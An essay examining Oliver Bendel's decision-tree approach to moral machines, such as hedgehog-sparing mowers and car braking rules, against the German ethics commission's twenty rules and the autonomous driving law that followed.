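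The 2017 design makes an exception for spiders, woodlice and flies, because some people buy a vacuum cleaner to get rid of them. Bendel admits that this contradicts the animal-friendly approach, but he finds it acceptable because manufacturers can offer different devices and the owner's morality is what counts at home. In 2019 and 2020, he and his team built a robot lawnmower on similar lines, HAPPY HEDGEHOG, which uses thermal images and machine learning to recognise hedgehogs and stops mowing when it detects one. Bendel describes it in his abstracts and acknowledges that it has obvious weaknesses.

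These machines show that the method can work, but their task is much easier than a car's. A vacuum cleaner or mower can stop in any uncertain situation, usually leaving at worst an unfinished floor or lawn, whereas a car that stops without warning on a motorway may kill someone.

### Weaknesses of the tree

Bendel lists several drawbacks of decision trees in the 2016 paper. Designers may add redundant questions, and the actions at the end are not right merely because the machine can perform them. Detailed reasons are hard to fit on a screen, and moving them to a separate document makes the model harder to follow. He also sees a risk that designers will work with a layman's understanding of ethics and ignore its main theories. His own tree is open to the same criticism, because he gives animals priority by size and rarity without deciding between a duty to each animal and the best overall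 result.

Another difficulty is that many people would rather run over a giant tarantula than a newborn kitten, even if the tarantula belonged to a rarer species. Bendel does not want developers to ignore such feelings, and thinks morality at its best includes instinct and empathy as well as measurement. But he hopes machines will make the debate more rational, because ugly animals deserve protection too.

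Uncertainty is the most serious drawback for a car. Bendel asks, but does not answer, what happens if measurements are unreliable, if people deliberately deceive the cameras, or if the moral module conflicts with the one that operates the vehicle. Unreliable measurements are especially hard to handle in a decision tree whose questions allow only yes or no.

Suppose the software estimates a 5% chance that a shape on the road is a child and a 95% chance that it is a plastic bag. Out of 100 such shapes, about 5 will be children. If the car treats every shape as human, it will also brake hard for about 95 bags, and some of those stops may cause rear-end collisions. If it brakes only when a shape is more likely than not to be human, it will drive at all the children. Whoever sets the threshold has to weigh a risk to one person against risks to others, even though the car never compares two victims.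 Bendel suggests Bayesian networks, which calculate with probabilities, as a possible alternative to decision trees. They would make the uncertainty explicit, but the designer would still have to decide how much risk to a possible child is acceptable.

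## How far the German rules agree with him

In his interview with ti&m, given after autumn 2023, Bendel recalls the 2012 scoring formula and his advice against using it. He says that the German government's ethics commission on automated driving "came to the same conclusion".

Bendel is right if he means only that formula, which rated people by age as well as counting them. The commission rejected any rating of this kind. But he also thinks a car should not count its victims, and the commission did not go that far.

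### Who sat on the commission

The transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed the commission, which first met on September 30, 2016. According to Science Media Center's *Automatisiertes Fahren* (2016), its tasks included working out how automated cars should behave in an accident and possibly writing guidelines for programmers. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The other 13 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. In June 2017 the ministry, then known as BMVI, published the commission's 20 rules in *Ethik-Kommission Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren* (2017).

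Bendel is not on the ministry's list of commission members (BMDV, *Mitglieder der Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren*). He was also not one of the outside experts who spoke to the commission in January 2017, when the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin covered dilemmas. A footnote on counting victims cites several philosophers and criminal lawyers, but not Bendel. None of this suggests that he influenced the rules, and in the interview he claims only that the conclusions match.

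### Personal features and animals

Rule 9 strictly prohibits a car from rating potential victims by personal features such as age, sex, and physical or mental constitution. These examples cover most of what the student's formula used, so Bendel and the commission fully agree about qualifying.

The rules also nearly agree with Bendel about animals. Rule 7 gives human life the highest priority when a car can't avoid all harm, and requires programmers to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injuries to people. The commission saw a problem with this ranking, because property damage can hurt people later, for example if a tanker leaks or a city loses power. It adopted the ranking anyway because engineers could already implement it, but not yet a full forecast of consequences.

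Bendel would let a car brake or swerve for a hedgehog only if this endangers no road user. His condition satisfies rule 7 and is arguably stricter, because it rules out even a small risk to people. Once the car can exclude injuries to people, the commission puts the protection of "more highly developed" animals above avoiding ordinary property damage. The car should then dent its bumper on a fence to spare a deer, a choice that Bendel's decision tree does not settle. But the commission does not define a highly developed animal, so it is unclear whether Bendel's frog would count.

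### Dilemmas that nobody can program properly

Rule 8 is about genuine dilemmas, such as a decision between one life and another. The commission thinks these decisions depend so much on the particular situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it, that no one can standardise them or program them in a way that is beyond ethical doubt.

The German rules give the example of a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others. The driver acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court decides this afterwards, when it can consider the special circumstances, whereas a programmer would have to decide in advance for all such cases.

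This sounds like Bendel's view of complex moral machines, but the commission, like Misselhorn, assumes that a human driver has time to choose, which Bendel doubts. BMVI describes a car on a cliff road with children playing ahead. The driver could go over the cliff or accept the children's deaths. If software makes the choice, somebody else has decided whether the driver dies, even if most people would call the decision right.

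Rule 8 also leaves the developer without instructions. Hermann Winner, a professor of automotive engineering in Darmstadt, complained in the Science Media Center's *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor* (2017) that the rules contain hardly any concrete guidance for programmers, and gave rule 8 as an example.

### Reducing the number of victims

After banning distinctions by personal features, rule 9 makes three more points:

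- A car may not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of people injured may be defensible.
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic may not sacrifice people who do not.

The first two seem to contradict each other. The commission tries to reconcile them by looking at what the programmer knows. In a 2006 ruling on shooting down hijacked planes, the Constitutional Court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would treat them as mere instruments. A programmer's position is different because nobody knows yet who will be hurt. If the software reduces every road user's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest beforehand, including that of the people it later kills. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk although it will harm a few people whom nobody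 can identify in advance.

This is a version of the argument about people who don't yet know where they will be standing when the brakes fail, but the condition of equal reduction is hard to meet. In a hypothetical town, 9,000 people drive and 1,000 cycle. With the old software, 16 drivers and 4 cyclists die in a decade. With new software that steers away from full cars, 6 drivers and 6 cyclists die. Total deaths fall from 20 to 12, but a cyclist's risk rises from 0.4% to 0.6%. The cyclists have a good reason to refuse the new software, so it fails the commission's test. The lane positions that people chose in Krügel and Uhl's survey could fail for the same reason, since they move risk towards people who travel alone.

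The commission also refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It classifies every killing by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong and says that nobody has a duty to die for others. So it appears to allow software that reduces the number of victims overall, but not software that sacrifices the smaller group in a particular crash. A programmer will struggle to separate the two, because the overall number is the sum of the victims in particular crashes.

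Experts emphasized different points in the text. Winner said that the commission considered programming to reduce injuries permissible. Raúl Rojas, a Berlin computer scientist, stressed in the same Science Media Center article that dilemmas should not arise, since a computer should not weigh person A against person B. Bendel's claim that the rules agree with him fits Rojas's emphasis much better than Winner's.

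### When everybody is already in danger

The commission could not agree on what a car should do if several people are already in immediate danger and it can save only some of them. It thought one could defend requiring the car to choose the option with the fewest deaths, but it said its discussion was unfinished and recommended more research.

One member was bolder in an interview with the trade newspaper Automobilwoche. Suppose three children jump into a narrow road, one in front of the car's left wing and two in front of the right. The member considers it defensible only to hold course and hit all three, or to steer left and hit one. The member would steer left, and accepts that this means quantifying human lives.

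That directly contradicts Bendel, although the example needs less counting than the member suggests. If the car holds its course, it hits all three children. Steering left would save two and leave the child on the left no worse off, which even someone who refuses to compare numbers could accept. Steering right would also be better than hitting all three, because it would save the child on the left. Numbers matter only for the choice between left and right. A designer who followed Bendel strictly would have no reason to prefer either side, and might let the car hit all three to avoid choosing.

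The member rules out sacrificing people who are not already in danger. If two badly injured people are lying in the road and the car could avoid them only by running over a third person who was safe, the member says it must not swerve, because nobody in a society like Germany's has to give up their life for the community. In Bendel's robot car problem, the man at the side is in the third person's position. The member would therefore let the car hit the five people ahead, as would a designer who concluded from Bendel's refusal to count people that the car should stay in its lane.

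"Uninvolved" has a slightly different meaning in rule 9, though. The rule protects people who take no part in creating traffic risks, while the member's principle protects anyone who is not yet in danger. A passenger in a car in the next lane is safe for now but does take part in traffic, so the member's principle clearly protects them, but rule 9 may not.

Bendel's version of the fat man case is harder for the member. Everyone is already in the car's lane, so under the principle the car should apparently do whatever kills the fewest people. But the car would be using the man's body as a barrier, which comes close to treating him as an instrument. The fact that he was already in danger does not obviously remove that objection.

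The same interview contains an argument against random choice that Bendel left out when he rejected the idea. A random generator might appeal to some people because it makes them feel that they had nothing to do with the outcome, but installing it is a human decision, and whoever installs it remains responsible.

### What became law

In August 2017 the government responded with an action plan (Bundesregierung, 2017). It promised binding rules for programming cars and named three principles: avoid dilemmas as far as possible, put people before property, and never classify people by personal features. The plan includes the ban on offsetting victims against one another in its summary of the commission's findings, but not in its list of principles for the future law.

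The 2021 act on autonomous driving has the same omission. Parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) sets out the act's requirements in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026). A driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system. If the car cannot avoid all harm, the system must weigh the interests at stake and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weight those lives by personal characteristics.

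The act neither forbids a car to count victims nor requires it to save the greater number. A manufacturer could apparently satisfy this provision with a car that steers towards the smaller group or with one that always stays in its lane. The act therefore includes Bendel's ban on qualifying but not his ban on quantifying. Most German legal scholars think the constitution's guarantee of human dignity forbids offsetting lives against each other, so a manufacturer whose cars counted victims would still take a legal risk.

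The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's ordinance *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022) adds that the car may not put the safety of its occupants above that of other road users or bystanders. The car must also detect people, animals and things around it, predict how they will move, weigh the risks and then carry out a suitable manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving. Bendel's braking tree could be only one part of such a system, because it makes no predictions and does not steer.

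Both the tree and the law rely on the car being able to tell people from objects. In slides for a conference on vehicle approval, Fischer (2025), a transport researcher at the German Aerospace Center, notes that doing this reliably still takes a lot of technical effort. Fischer proposes that regulators allow approaches that depend on the car's speed.

Lawmakers have not changed the accident-avoidance rule since. The government's January 2026 bill to amend the Road Traffic Act, Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), changed the section containing it only to admit cars with EU type approval. The EU's technical rules for these cars also forbid weighting people by personal features and don't specify whether the number of people may count. Parliament passed the bill on March 26, and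 the amendments in Deutscher Bundestag's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) do not affect that section. Another bill from August, Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Bürokratierückbau im Verkehrsbereich* (2026), does not affect it either.

### Approved roads

German law also limits where driverless cars may go, as Bendel wanted, but in a different way. The car's keeper has to define an operating area, a particular set of public roads, and the responsible authority has to approve it. According to the ordinance, the authority must find that the car can drive there by itself, that the roads meet its technical needs, and that the car will not endanger people much more than the usual local traffic does.

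Under the commission's Rule 5, engineers should prevent dilemmas from arising, for example by restricting cars to traffic environments they can control. Bendel gives the same reason for his restrictions, but he sorts roads by type, allowing motorways and excluding cities for now, whereas the authority examines each area and can approve a city street. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that public transport projects are testing driverless vehicles in many German cities. The fixed areas may be temporary, since the Deutscher Bundestag said in 2021 that these cars would operate there "at first".

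The commission's general test for admitting driverless cars is whether they cause less harm than human drivers. Rule 6 adds that introducing them may be ethically required if they prevent accidents. One member, Armin Grunwald, had told the Science Media Center at the outset that the main ethical problem was ordinary traffic, which killed about 3,500 people a year in Germany, rather than the rare borderline case. By the commission's test, injury figures like Waymo's are a reason to let the cars into cities.

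Bendel and the German rules also differ on how much control people on board should have. He wants them to be able to intervene, including in emergencies. Under rule 17, designers should all but rule out sudden handovers to the driver, and rule 19 requires the car to reach a safe state without human help. The 2021 act puts the responsible human outside the car, as a "technical supervisor" who can switch off the driving function or approve a manoeuvre remotely. Passengers can also switch off the driving function, but the car then stops in the safest place it can find.

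German law separately permits cars closer to Bendel's hybrid. The driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both had approval for such systems, but announced in early 2026 that they would drop them because the systems cost too much and few customers wanted them.
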